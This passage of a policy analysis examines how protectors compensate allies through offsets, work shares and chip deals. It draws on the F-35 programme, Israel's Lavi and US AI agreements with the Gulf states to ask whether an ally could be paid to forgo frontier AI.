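Japan's most visible concession was control over territory. American negotiators refused even to discuss returning Okinawa in 1951, and the United States governed it until 1972. The security treaty also let the United States make all the basic decisions about its forces on the main islands. Yoshida answered fears that Japan would become a colony by telling an American diplomat that the United States had once been a British colony and was now stronger than Britain.

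Japan also lost some control of its foreign policy. Yoshida believed Japan could help draw China away from the Soviet Union, and at first many anti-communist governments held similar views. *In the Shadow of the Monolith* (2016) traces how this policy gradually lost ground to Dulles's approach. After the San Francisco conference, Japan made peace with the Nationalist government on Taiwan and had no diplomatic relations with Beijing until 1972.

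The alliance drew Japan into a war as well. From October 1950, Japanese minesweepers cleared the waters off Korea for about two months. Hoshiro reports that they disposed of 27 mines and that one vessel sank, leaving one man dead and 18 injured. Yoshida ordered officials to keep the operation secret because it might have violated the constitution, and the public did not learn of it for about thirty years.

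Both governments were often secretive. According to a record at the Truman Library, Acheson told Yoshida in September 1951 that the terms of the security treaty should stay secret so that they would not dominate the peace conference, and Yoshida agreed. Secrecy may be convenient for a government that expects its voters to dislike a bargain, but voters who did not know the terms have less reason to support them later.

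Other critics thought Japan had done too little. *Remembering 1951*, an essay published by Nippon.com, argues that the country shirked its responsibilities after Yoshida and came to believe in a "free lunch".

Japan's defence spending stayed low long after the boom ended. Chai's *Entrenching the Yoshida Defense Doctrine* gives a figure of 0.96% of output in 1995, or about 1.3% with military pensions. The Diplomat's *Intensifying China-US Rivalry Imperils the 'Yoshida Doctrine'* (2023) argues that rivalry between China and the United States has put the doctrine under strain. In December 2022 the Japanese government adopted a target of 2% by 2027, and in 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi brought it forward to the year ending in March 2026. Japan also passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use at home. If a protector now asked Japan to leave frontier AI to others, it would be asking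 Japan to give up part of its plan for growth, a sacrifice Yoshida never had to make.

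## Work shares and offsets in allied fighter aircraft programmes

The security treaty did not mention the markets and licences that Japan gained from American policy and a nearby war. By contrast, countries that buy American weapons often bargain openly for economic benefits. An offset is work, investment or technology that an arms seller gives the buyer's industry as part of a sale. A work share is one country's portion of production when several build a weapon together. Fighter aircraft are among the most expensive weapons that allies buy, so fighter contracts give a good idea of how much industrial benefit can accompany protection.

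### How buyers and sellers count offsets

A direct offset concerns the weapon itself, as when local firms make some of its parts. An indirect offset can be almost anything else, from a loan to an order for unrelated goods. *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2016), a study by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which collects data on these deals, explains the accounting with an imaginary sale. A country buys ten jet fighters for $500 million and requires offsets worth 100% of the price, which the seller provides as follows.

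| What the seller provides | Type | Actual value | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology to repair the jets | Direct | $30 million | $180 million |
| Production of parts by local firms | Direct | $240 million | $240 million |
| Purchase of marble statues for resale | Indirect | $45 million | $45 million |
| Submarine technology | Indirect | $35 million | $35 million |
| Total | | $350 million | $500 million |

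In a hypothetical jet sale, the buyer badly wants to maintain the jets itself, so it credits the repair technology at six times its value. The seller therefore earns $500 million of offset credit for benefits worth $350 million. Multipliers matter less in real deals. Between 1993 and 2015, American firms received $88.8 billion of credit for offsets worth $75.6 billion.

Over the same years they promised offsets equal to 61% of the value of the contracts that included them. Buyers received mostly orders, with purchases of existing goods making up 39% of the offsets by value and subcontracts for parts about 20%. Technology transfer made up about 18%.

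Newer figures are slow to appear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026) gives June 2026 as the deadline for firms to report on 2025, but the latest study on its *Offsets in Defense Trade* page dates from May 2024. Transparency International U.S.'s *Blissfully Blind* (2024) quotes the department's figures for 2021, when firms reported only $1.41 billion of new offset agreements. About a third of the offsets they delivered that year were direct and two-thirds indirect.

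The anti-corruption group thinks companies report far too little. It multiplied the value of sales Washington had approved by each buyer's required percentage, and estimated $26.1 billion to $34.5 billion of obligations for fiscal year 2021 from one government sales programme alone. This method probably overstates the total, since some approved sales shrink or fall through, and others lead to agreements only years later. The true figure may well lie between the companies' reported total and the group's estimate.

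Transparency International U.S. also argues that the buyer usually pays for its own offsets, because the seller recovers the cost through the price of the weapons. If so, an offset mostly moves money from the buyer's defence budget to its industry. An ally that gave up frontier AI would need a transfer funded by the protector, since the ally can subsidise its own firms without help.

Some governments want offsets because they doubt that their protector will defend them. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have built up their arms industries partly because they worry that the United States might not honour its security guarantees. The industrial benefits give them some protection if those guarantees fail, as well as income.

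During the Cold War, the American government negotiated offsets itself to strengthen its alliances. It stopped in 1990 and now officially considers offsets "economically inefficient and trade distorting". Federal agencies may not encourage them or commit firms to them, although the president can make exceptions. The ban applies to arms sales, so it would not stop the government from arranging a data centre or a shareholding for an ally.

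### Buying a place in the F-35 programme

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Eight partner countries helped pay for its development, in three tiers based on how much they contributed.

| Tier | Country | Contribution to development | Examples of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | about $2 billion | Rear fuselages, ejection seats |
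| 2 | Italy | about $1 billion | Wings, final assembly |
| 2 | Netherlands | about $800 million | Wiring, doors, engine maintenance |
| 3 | Turkey | about $175 million | Centre fuselages, cockpit displays |
| 3 | Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark | roughly $100–160 million each | Smaller structural parts |

*Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists what the partner governments expected in return for their money: some influence over the aircraft's requirements, better relations with American aerospace companies, and access to the programme's data.

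The partners agreed not to demand offsets or guaranteed work shares. Contributing to the programme gives their companies the chance to bid for contracts, and the main contractors choose the offer with the "best value", which takes account of quality and reliability as well as price. When Canada planned to require bidders in its own fighter competition to promise work for Canadian industry, American officials objected that this broke the partnership's terms, and Ottawa relaxed the requirement in 2019.

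Britain has done best. According to the National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025), British companies make at least 15% of each aircraft by value, although Britain is buying less than 5% of the aircraft. They have won £22 billion of contracts, while the government has spent about £11 billion on its F-35 force. Most of their F-35 income therefore comes from other countries' purchases, which rarely happens with an ordinary offset. Britain did well because it paid early and because its firms had skills the programme needed, including experience with jets that land vertically.

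The £22 billion is revenue, so it overstates the gain. The companies had to buy materials and employ engineers who could have done other work, so the benefit to Britain is the profit plus whatever those people and factories produced beyond their next best use. The £11 billion is also only part of the cost, which the National Audit Office estimates at £71 billion over the lifetime of 138 aircraft.

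Italy paid roughly €800 million for a plant at Cameri that assembles Italian and Dutch F-35s and makes wings for others. This gave Italy industrial capacity that it would not have won on price alone, but it risked having too few aircraft to assemble. The Dutch government asked the firms that benefited to pay back a percentage of their F-35 sales, so that they shared the cost of joining the programme. By 2021, Canada had paid in a little over $600 million and its firms had won about $2 billion of contracts, although it had not yet ordered any aircraft.

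### What the partners could not buy

In 2009 the programme's head of international affairs said that no partner would receive the aircraft's source code, the human-readable instructions from which engineers build its software. Without this code, a country can't change the main systems on its own. Israel, a customer rather than a partner, negotiated the right to add its own electronic warfare equipment but did not get general control of the software.

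Britain's early contribution gave it 25% of the votes on design and development and secured what it calls freedom of action, the ability to use the F-35 when and where it chooses. It did not give Britain control over upgrades. Britain wanted two missiles, Spear 3 and Meteor, on its F-35s by December 2024 and now expects them in full service in the early 2030s. The National Audit Office blames the delay on the suppliers, the Ministry of Defence's own contracts and the low priority that the international programme gave Meteor. The ministry also delayed a British facility for checking that the aircraft remain stealthy, to save £82 million over three years. Some of Britain's dependence therefore results from its own budget decisions.

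The partners don't own their spare parts either. GAO explains that the prime contractor manages a common pool for all users. That pool has grown more slowly than the fleet. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time aircraft could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. Block 4, a major upgrade, is also late, and GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) describes years of rising costs. The United States has these problems too, but it has ordered about 80% of the aircraft and has by far the most influence over the solutions.

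Japan faced a similar limit with an earlier fighter, the F-2. In 1987 it dropped plans for a purely national design and agreed to base the aircraft on the American F-16, with American firms doing about 40% of the work. The US government then withheld the flight-control source code, so Japanese engineers wrote their own, which they could do because Japan already had a capable aircraft industry.

### Turkey's removal

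Turkey planned to buy 100 F-35s, and its companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. It also wanted a long-range air defence system, and had sought technology transfer and joint production as part of a deal for the American Patriot. After years of talks failed to produce acceptable terms, it bought the Russian S-400 instead. The United States had warned Turkey that it could not have both the S-400 and the F-35, because it feared that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the aircraft.

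The first S-400 parts arrived in Turkey on 12 July 2019. Five days later the United States announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme. The Pentagon said that Turkish industry would lose more than $9 billion of expected work over the life of the programme, and that moving production elsewhere would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. Turkey had already paid for several aircraft, which never left American control.

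Turkey's suppliers gave it some bargaining power, but too little to prevent its removal from the programme. Replacing them took time, and the Pentagon planned to keep buying some Turkish parts until 2022, but the rest of the programme lost far less than Turkey did. A work share protects an ally only if the other members would find its contribution very hard to replace. Turkey's suppliers made 900 ordinary parts, which were easier to replace than one essential machine would have been.

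After the removal, Turkey stayed in NATO and the United States remained bound by Article 5. A protector can thus keep its security guarantee while ending the economic benefits that came with it, which is why the earlier inequality discounts the two promises separately. Turkey has since flown its own fighter, the Kaan, but the first prototypes use American engines.

### Second thoughts in Canada and Europe

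In 2025, disputes with the Trump administration over tariffs, Greenland and Ukraine led several allies to worry that they could be removed from the F-35 programme, as Turkey had been. Rumours spread of a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable the aircraft remotely. The F-35 programme office denied that one exists, but a protector that can withhold spare parts and software updates has little need for one.

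Canada agreed in January 2023 to buy 88 F-35s and had committed money for the first 16 when Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered a review of the other 72 in March 2025. Sweden's Saab offered to build its Gripen fighter in Canada and said this would create about 10,000 jobs, which gave Canada a reason to ask for more from the F-35 programme. The industry minister, Mélanie Joly, complained that Canada had not received enough work from the F-35. The review was still open at the end of 2025.

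European governments divided over whether to buy the F-35. Spain ruled it out in August 2025 in favour of European aircraft. Switzerland, which thought it had a fixed price, learned that it would have to pay more and decided in December to buy fewer than the 36 it had planned. But Denmark ordered another 16 despite its quarrel with Washington over Greenland, and Britain announced plans to buy at least 12 of a version that can carry nuclear weapons. Most governments that disliked depending on the United States accepted it because the F-35 is much better than the available alternatives at surviving modern air defences.

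Some allies are trying to avoid relying on an American design for their next fighter. Britain and Italy, two of the largest contributors to the F-35, agreed with Japan in December 2022 to develop a new fighter together for 2035. Both have found their work shares in the F-35 worth having, but not a replacement for the ability to design their own aircraft.

### How Israel gave up the Lavi

Most partners in the F-35 had no national fighter to give up, but Israel had the Lavi. It began developing the aircraft in 1980, with an American engine and more than $1 billion of American military aid, and flew the first prototype on 31 December 1986. The Israeli cabinet voted 12 to 11 to cancel the programme on 30 August 1987.

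The United States had pressed Israel for months to cancel the Lavi. A Pentagon team under Dov Zakheim calculated that each aircraft would cost about $22 million to build, while the Israeli estimate was about $15 million. Zakheim offered alternatives, including assembling F-16s in Israel with Israeli electronics. American officials also had an industrial motive, because the Lavi would have competed with American fighters for export orders while American taxpayers covered much of its cost.

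Israel's compensation for cancelling the Lavi included 60 more F-16s, which it bought with its US military aid. Washington also let it spend more of that aid with Israeli companies, about $400 million a year, instead of in the United States. This money helped cover the costs of cancellation. In 1988 the two governments agreed to develop the Arrow missile defence system. The United States paid about 80% of the first stage, and Israel Aircraft Industries, the Lavi's builder, led the work.

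Israel Aircraft Industries still dismissed several thousand people, and Israel lost its fighter industry. Some engineers emigrated, but most of the skills stayed in the country and turned out to have more valuable uses, as other engineers moved to the company's missile and satellite projects or to civilian firms. Israelis often credit these engineers with helping to start the country's technology boom of the 1990s. That is plausible, though the boom also owed much to engineers arriving from the former Soviet Union and to government support for venture capital.

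Israel kept its permission to spend aid at home long after it had lost any realistic chance of reviving the Lavi. The permission was worth about $815 million a year by the mid-2010s, and a 2016 agreement does not fully phase it out until 2028. This is longer than Stafford and Trager's model would suggest. The payments continued because they had support in Congress and served other purposes in the alliance. An ally with weaker support in Washington could not count on the same treatment.

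The Lavi gives some support to the idea of paying an ally to stop, but the price was low for reasons that may not apply to AI. The United States was already funding the project and could threaten to withdraw the money. Israel's army and air force commanders had other uses for the funds, and the finance ministry thought the aircraft unaffordable. Israel could also buy a fighter about as good as the Lavi. Much of the bargain therefore consisted of persuading a divided government to drop a project it would probably have regretted continuing. Restraint would cost far more for an ally whose AI laboratory was making money and attracting investors.

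### Sharing out the work of frontier AI

An F-35 has about 300,000 parts, and a factory that makes one of them can expect orders for decades. An AI developer, by contrast, trains a model once and can then copy it at almost no cost, so there is little repeat production to divide among allies. Splitting the central research among many sites would slow it down. An ally's share would therefore have to come from supplying inputs to the model or from the income it earns.

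Data centres are the easiest part of an allied project to place abroad, and chips and the buildings that hold them account for most of the cost in Leicht's estimate. The host country gains construction work, electricity sales and some tax, but it imports the chips, the most expensive part. The Gulf states have sought deals of this kind. A data centre is a safer asset than a specialised aircraft factory because its owner can run other models on it if one supplier withdraws, provided export rules and contracts allow it.

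If AI companies bought on best value, chip-making would go to countries that already have the skills. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea already earn this income without having promised to forgo anything, so continuing to buy from them would not compensate them. Other allies would need guaranteed shares, at a higher cost and probably a lower quality, which is the problem the F-35 partners tried to avoid. A few current suppliers do have the protection that Turkey lacked. Even with $600 million and a few years, no one could replace the Dutch machines that make advanced chips.

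Giving an ally equity, or part-ownership, in an AI company would not require dividing the work. At the rate of operating profit Anthropic was forecasting in May 2026, a 5% stake would earn about $112 million a year before tax, less than 0.005% of a $2.5 trillion national income. But the stake would become more valuable if AI companies earned very large profits, which is when an ally with no such company of its own would lose the most. Equity would therefore hedge against that loss better than a fixed payment, as long as the company's home government let foreign owners keep their shares and collect the profits.

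Research posts inside a frontier laboratory would give an ally knowledge as well as income. Britain has 38 staff in the F-35 programme office, more than any other partner, and one of them leads the search for savings. Research posts could help an ally keep the ability to restart its own AI development, which would give the protector a reason to keep paying. They would also spread methods the protector wants to contain. Model weights and training methods are the AI equivalent of the F-35's source code, which the United States has refused to share even with allies that helped pay for it.

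Governments can attach offsets to computing contracts. Janes reports that Israel obtained a commitment of $200 million in offsets when it hired Google and Amazon for its Project Nimbus cloud service. Many other countries have agreed under World Trade Organization rules not to demand offsets in civilian purchases, so they would need a separate agreement to do the same. They would also have to check that a company was not claiming credit for a data centre it had already planned to build.

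The small scale of work shares is a bigger obstacle than law. Britain has the best work share of any F-35 partner, yet its £22 billion of contracts since 2001 average less than £1 billion a year, under 0.1% of its national output. If forgoing AI cost a country 1% of its output, a work share as successful as Britain's would replace less than a tenth of the loss, even if every pound of revenue were profit. Buyers negotiate offsets as a percentage of a weapon's price, so they can estimate what an offset is worth even when the price rises, as it has for the F-35. An ally that forgoes AI would give up gains across its whole economy, and nobody can state the size of those gains in advance. A payment linked to the growth of AI revenue would follow them better than a list of contracts would.

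None of these shares would secure an ally's access to the model itself, either. Foreign users of two Anthropic models lost access to them in June 2026. An ally would need a separate promise of access, and preferably a copy of a good model on computers it controls.

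## The Gulf chip deals as a trade of security, capital and computing power

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar depend heavily on the United States for their defence. Since 2024 the UAE and Saudi Arabia have also bargained with Washington for AI chips, which nobody else can sell them in similar quantity and quality. In return they have offered to invest in the United States, limit their dealings with Chinese suppliers and follow American security rules in their data centres. Unlike the ally in the bargain considered so far, the Gulf states pay their protector and have not promised to stop building AI.

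### Microsoft and G42

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. In April 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the money came with an assurance agreement that the companies wrote in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. G42 also removed its Huawei equipment for the investment, according to The Next Web.

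The partnership gave G42 money and a powerful American partner, but advanced chips still required export licences. In its last days, the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers and put the UAE in the middle one, which capped the number of chips the country could buy. The Trump administration scrapped this system on 13 May 2025. According to a report by the Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee, the UAE could then receive three or four times as many chips as before.

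### The Abu Dhabi campus

Two days later, President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, American companies would operate the data centres, and only large American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power. The two governments would also tighten checks on customers. The announcement contained no promise to defend the UAE. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the agreement contained "strong security guarantees", but he meant guarantees against the diversion of American technology.

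If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the 5-gigawatt campus could run about 2.5 million chips, somewhat fewer than the roughly three million in Leicht's plan for a competitive allied laboratory.

The chips came slowly at first. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports a planned limit of 500,000 chips a year, up from 100,000 in an earlier proposal. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved computing power equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced GB300 processors for G42. That was 7% of the annual limit, although American companies in the UAE were also to receive chips. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2026.

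In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for many of these purchases. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, to buy advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can do the same. G42 and its cloud company, Core42, have this right only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. The rule also makes it easier for the UAE to buy military items, satellites and civil nuclear equipment. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status.

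Construction of the campus is at an early stage. Work on the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the full campus, were due in 2026. On 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) still described them as "supposed to be live this year". The Emirati embassy gives 500 megawatts for 2026, but the ambassador planned for 200 in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025).

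### Saudi Arabia's combined package

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman reached agreements on AI and defence during the same visit to Washington in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists a Strategic Defense Agreement, future deliveries of F-35s, nearly 300 tanks, and an AI memorandum that gives Saudi Arabia access to American systems. Saudi Arabia raised its pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, and agreed to help pay America's defence costs.

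According to the White House, the defence agreement strengthens deterrence and makes it easier for American arms companies to work in Saudi Arabia. The White House mentions no duty to defend the kingdom, so the agreement it describes falls short of a security guarantee. The sale of the fighters is also uncertain, since Congress must approve it, according to CFR, an American foreign policy institute.

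On 19 November the Commerce Department approved chips for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, on the same scale and under similar conditions as for G42. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes a data centre with AMD and Cisco that would start at 100 megawatts and grow to 1 gigawatt, and a 500-megawatt project with Nvidia. These agreements are permissions and plans, and include no delivery figures. The UAE's change of status in July 2026 did not apply to Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences.

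### The promise to Qatar

Qatar received the clearest promise of defence. After Israel attacked Doha in September 2025, Trump signed an executive order on 29 September, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, October 2025). The order commits the United States to treat any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. The United States would respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary, and the two countries' armed forces are to plan the response together.

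CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls such an explicit guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country. Gambrell (2025), in *Trump signs order vowing to defend Qatar*, thought it unclear how much weight the pledge would carry. Qatar could not enforce the order in court, and a later president could revoke it without congressional approval.

The order cites Qatar's role as a host to American forces and a mediator in conflicts to justify the guarantee. It does not mention AI, chips or investment. A data centre could count as critical infrastructure, which would make the order the closest thing to a written promise to defend computing power in the Gulf. But that does not appear to have been its purpose.

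### Which links are in writing

The idea that the Gulf states trade money and loyalty for chips and protection combines several exchanges, some of them better documented than others.

| Exchange | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Chips for investment in the United States | Official statements mention both together |
| Chips for security rules | Conditions in the approvals |
| Chips for military cooperation | The July 2026 rule gives cooperation as a reason |
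| Chips for distance from China | Mainly press reports |
| Protection for investment or distance from China | Inferred from timing |

The strongest written evidence of such a trade concerns the UAE. The Commerce Department cited Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, when it announced the UAE's new status in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It also noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, further licences were to depend on how these investments progressed.

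The security conditions are equally explicit. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quoted the State Department's promise of continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The condition about China is less clear. The Commerce Department's campus announcement does not mention China, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), says the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology.

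No published term makes American protection depend on AI. The Saudi case comes closest, because the security and AI agreements came from the same visit and, according to Argaam's *Saudi Arabia, US sign strategic AI partnership* (2025), the joint statement on AI refers to deepening "shared security commitments". The shared visit shows that the governments negotiated the two subjects together, but they may still have settled each one without making it conditional on the other.

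The Gulf states also give up less money than the size of their pledges suggests. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, or $140 billion a year, which is about a quarter of its national output, but it would own the assets it buys. If it invested the full sum and earned one percentage point less than it could have elsewhere, the pledge would cost it $14 billion a year.

### Alignment without abstention

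No published term requires a Gulf state to stop training AI models. The UAE and Saudi Arabia continue to develop their own language models, and in October 2026 G42 signed memoranda with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's company, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026). Licence-free chips should make it easier for Emirati agencies to train models.

The UAE has agreed to forgo technology before. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and it received help with civilian nuclear power. Neither government has announced a comparable promise for AI.

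Washington gets the Gulf states' geopolitical alignment. AI Frontiers describes a middle course between treating AI as a weapon and treating it as oil, in which a great power attaches conditions to its exports to build alliances and shut its rival out of the market. The Gulf deals fit this description well because they give American companies a large market and leave Huawei with a smaller one, whatever the Gulf states do with their own models.

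The UAE's behaviour supports the objection that protection can't replace the gains from AI. It already hosted American troops, and the United States named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. It still wanted chips enough to offer very large investments and accept foreign monitoring. However, the designation doesn't oblige the United States to defend the UAE, so the UAE has never had to choose between AI and a firm guarantee. It also hopes that AI will replace some of its oil income, so it would lose more by forgoing AI than many allies would.

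The condition on G42's ownership could come closer to restraint. According to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg, G42's managers have tentatively discussed letting American companies buy more than half of the firm, so that it can keep buying chips after April 2027. American owners could then decide which models the UAE's leading AI company trains, but Emirati universities and government laboratories would still be free to build their own models.

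### The war with Iran

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The attacks cut their power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site supported American military and intelligence operations.

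Later that month Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared regional sites connected with 18 American technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed it on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran also targeted.

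In September, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. The first phase would continue with better protection, but the rest would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

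American protection did not prevent these attacks, and the American bases helped to provoke them. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens. Yet the UAE moved closer to the United States. It supported the American campaign, and after the first chips arrived, Al Otaiba said, "We are not hedging." In the earlier inequality, the war may have lowered p (the UAE's estimate of the chance that its protector would help), but it also raised V (the value of that help).

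Saudi Arabia had been more cautious even before the war. In September 2025, two months before its agreement with Washington, it signed a mutual defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan.

### Protecting data centres on allied soil

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines what the United States risks by putting them abroad. Spies or criminals might steal chips or model weights, and saboteurs might damage the systems. The host government might use its laws to obtain data or change how a company operates. If American AI came to rely on foreign sites that were slow to replace, the hosts would gain bargaining power in a dispute, and the United States might have to make new commitments to defend them.

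That last risk appeals to an ally because a protector with expensive chips on the ally's soil has a stronger reason to defend it, so its security guarantee is easier to believe. But data centres are a weaker commitment than soldiers, because an attack on a base kills Americans and puts pressure on Washington to respond. A company that expects a war can copy its model weights to the United States and move its customers' work elsewhere, so it might lose billions of dollars of equipment without losing the technology.

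Brookings also warns that no agreement with a host can guarantee the physical safety of a data centre. Strong walls, underground sites and air defences are expensive, and they may not stop repeated attacks by swarms of cheap drones or damage to the surrounding power supply. The UAE's redesign spreads the campus out, which can reduce the losses from each strike but creates more sites to defend.

The danger of hosting computers abroad depends partly on what they do. A finished model answers customers sooner when it runs near them, but training a model depends much less on location. An American company could serve Gulf customers from Abu Dhabi and do its most sensitive training at home, which would limit both its exposure and the knowledge that reached the host. Brookings wants governments to judge each case of foreign hosting by the work, the operator and the host's relations with the United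 States.

### Diversion and control

China could benefit from Gulf chips if smugglers brought them to China or if Chinese companies rented them in the Gulf. In 2025, a Reuters source named the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore among the countries from which organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud also had operations in the UAE at the time. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that, after the July rule, critics worried about Chinese companies renting the chips.

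Individual chips are the easiest to smuggle. Brookings notes that an Nvidia H100 is fairly easy to carry, while Cerebras's much larger chip is harder to steal. Counting the equipment in a data centre would reveal missing chips, but not who was using the rest. G42 is therefore testing a monitoring system. According to the embassy, it uses cryptography to track the work on G42's clusters and lets American partners check in real time that only authorised customers have access.

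This system would ease much of the worry about renting if it works as described and American officials can check it independently. But the embassy describes it as being for G42, while the July rule also lets Emirati ministries and the armed forces buy chips without a licence. These buyers must still obey other export rules on forbidden uses and users. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains that Washington usually grants this trade status to states it trusts as a whole. The UAE belongs to none of the four main international export control groups, so American officials vet its companies by name, although they have approved its government agencies as a group.

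Control of the computing power is divided. On the Abu Dhabi campus, American operators can refuse a customer, the Commerce Department can restrict future chips, and the UAE has authority over the land and electricity. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that the Emirati and Saudi projects vary considerably in how much operational control the United States keeps.

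Chips that an Emirati agency owns and runs give the UAE more independence than a subscription to an American model. If Washington stopped deliveries, the agency could keep using the chips it had for years, including to train models, although they would fall behind newer ones. In Stafford and Trager's terms, supplying chips this way helps the ally keep its ability to compete, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

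### A mixed package or a sale of computing power

Supporters say the deals can benefit both sides. New Lines Institute (2026) argues that the UAE framework can help the United States build AI capacity at home as well as in the Gulf. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that Chinese companies can't match the number or quality of American chips, so Washington can demand concessions and direct Gulf capital towards American priorities. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, favours continuing the partnerships, but with safeguards to stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in computing power.

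Critics fear that Washington is selling a strategic asset. In 2025, according to Just Security, an unnamed administration official warned that the most powerful AI training facility of 2029 might be in the UAE. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) concludes that the July rule relaxed controls significantly and that it is unclear what the United States received in return.

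Some critics also suspect that private interests influenced the terms. The July rule promises MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, favourable treatment on chip licences. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Lutnick to testify about the rule. The connection does not show that anyone traded favours, but it might make a later administration want to undo the deal.

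The large transfer that critics fear has mostly not happened so far, because the campus has yet to reach a twentieth of its planned size. The United States has also benefited from Emirati help during the war and the removal of Huawei equipment from G42. But Leber and colleagues have a good point about the timing, because Washington dropped the licences while much of the promised investment was still to come, and it set no expiry date for government buyers. It kept its strongest leverage over G42, whose access it described in April as continuing and then limited to nine months in July. According to The Next Web, the UAE obtained a time-limited permission in return for each concession.

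Few other allies could copy the arrangement. The Gulf states have cheap energy, quick permits and more capital than they can invest at home. A poorer ally would have to offer something else in exchange for chips.

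## The American AI export programme and Pax Silica

The Gulf states bargained for American AI country by country. Since July 2025 the United States has also set up two schemes for friendly countries in general. The American AI export programme promotes American AI to foreign buyers, and Pax Silica is a coalition to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. Both offer economic benefits that a promise of defence alone does not, so a protector that wanted to add such benefits would probably start with them.

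### What a full-stack package contains

President Trump created the export programme on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). Its stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The main tool is the full-stack export package, a single offer that must include hardware and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care or farming.

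Groups of companies, called consortia, propose the packages. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules. An American company must lead each consortium, and Chinese companies can't join. American content should make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware, and American owners must hold at least 51% of the company that owns the model. The ownership rule is looser for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For example, a French open-weight model could qualify if a majority-American company installed and supported it.

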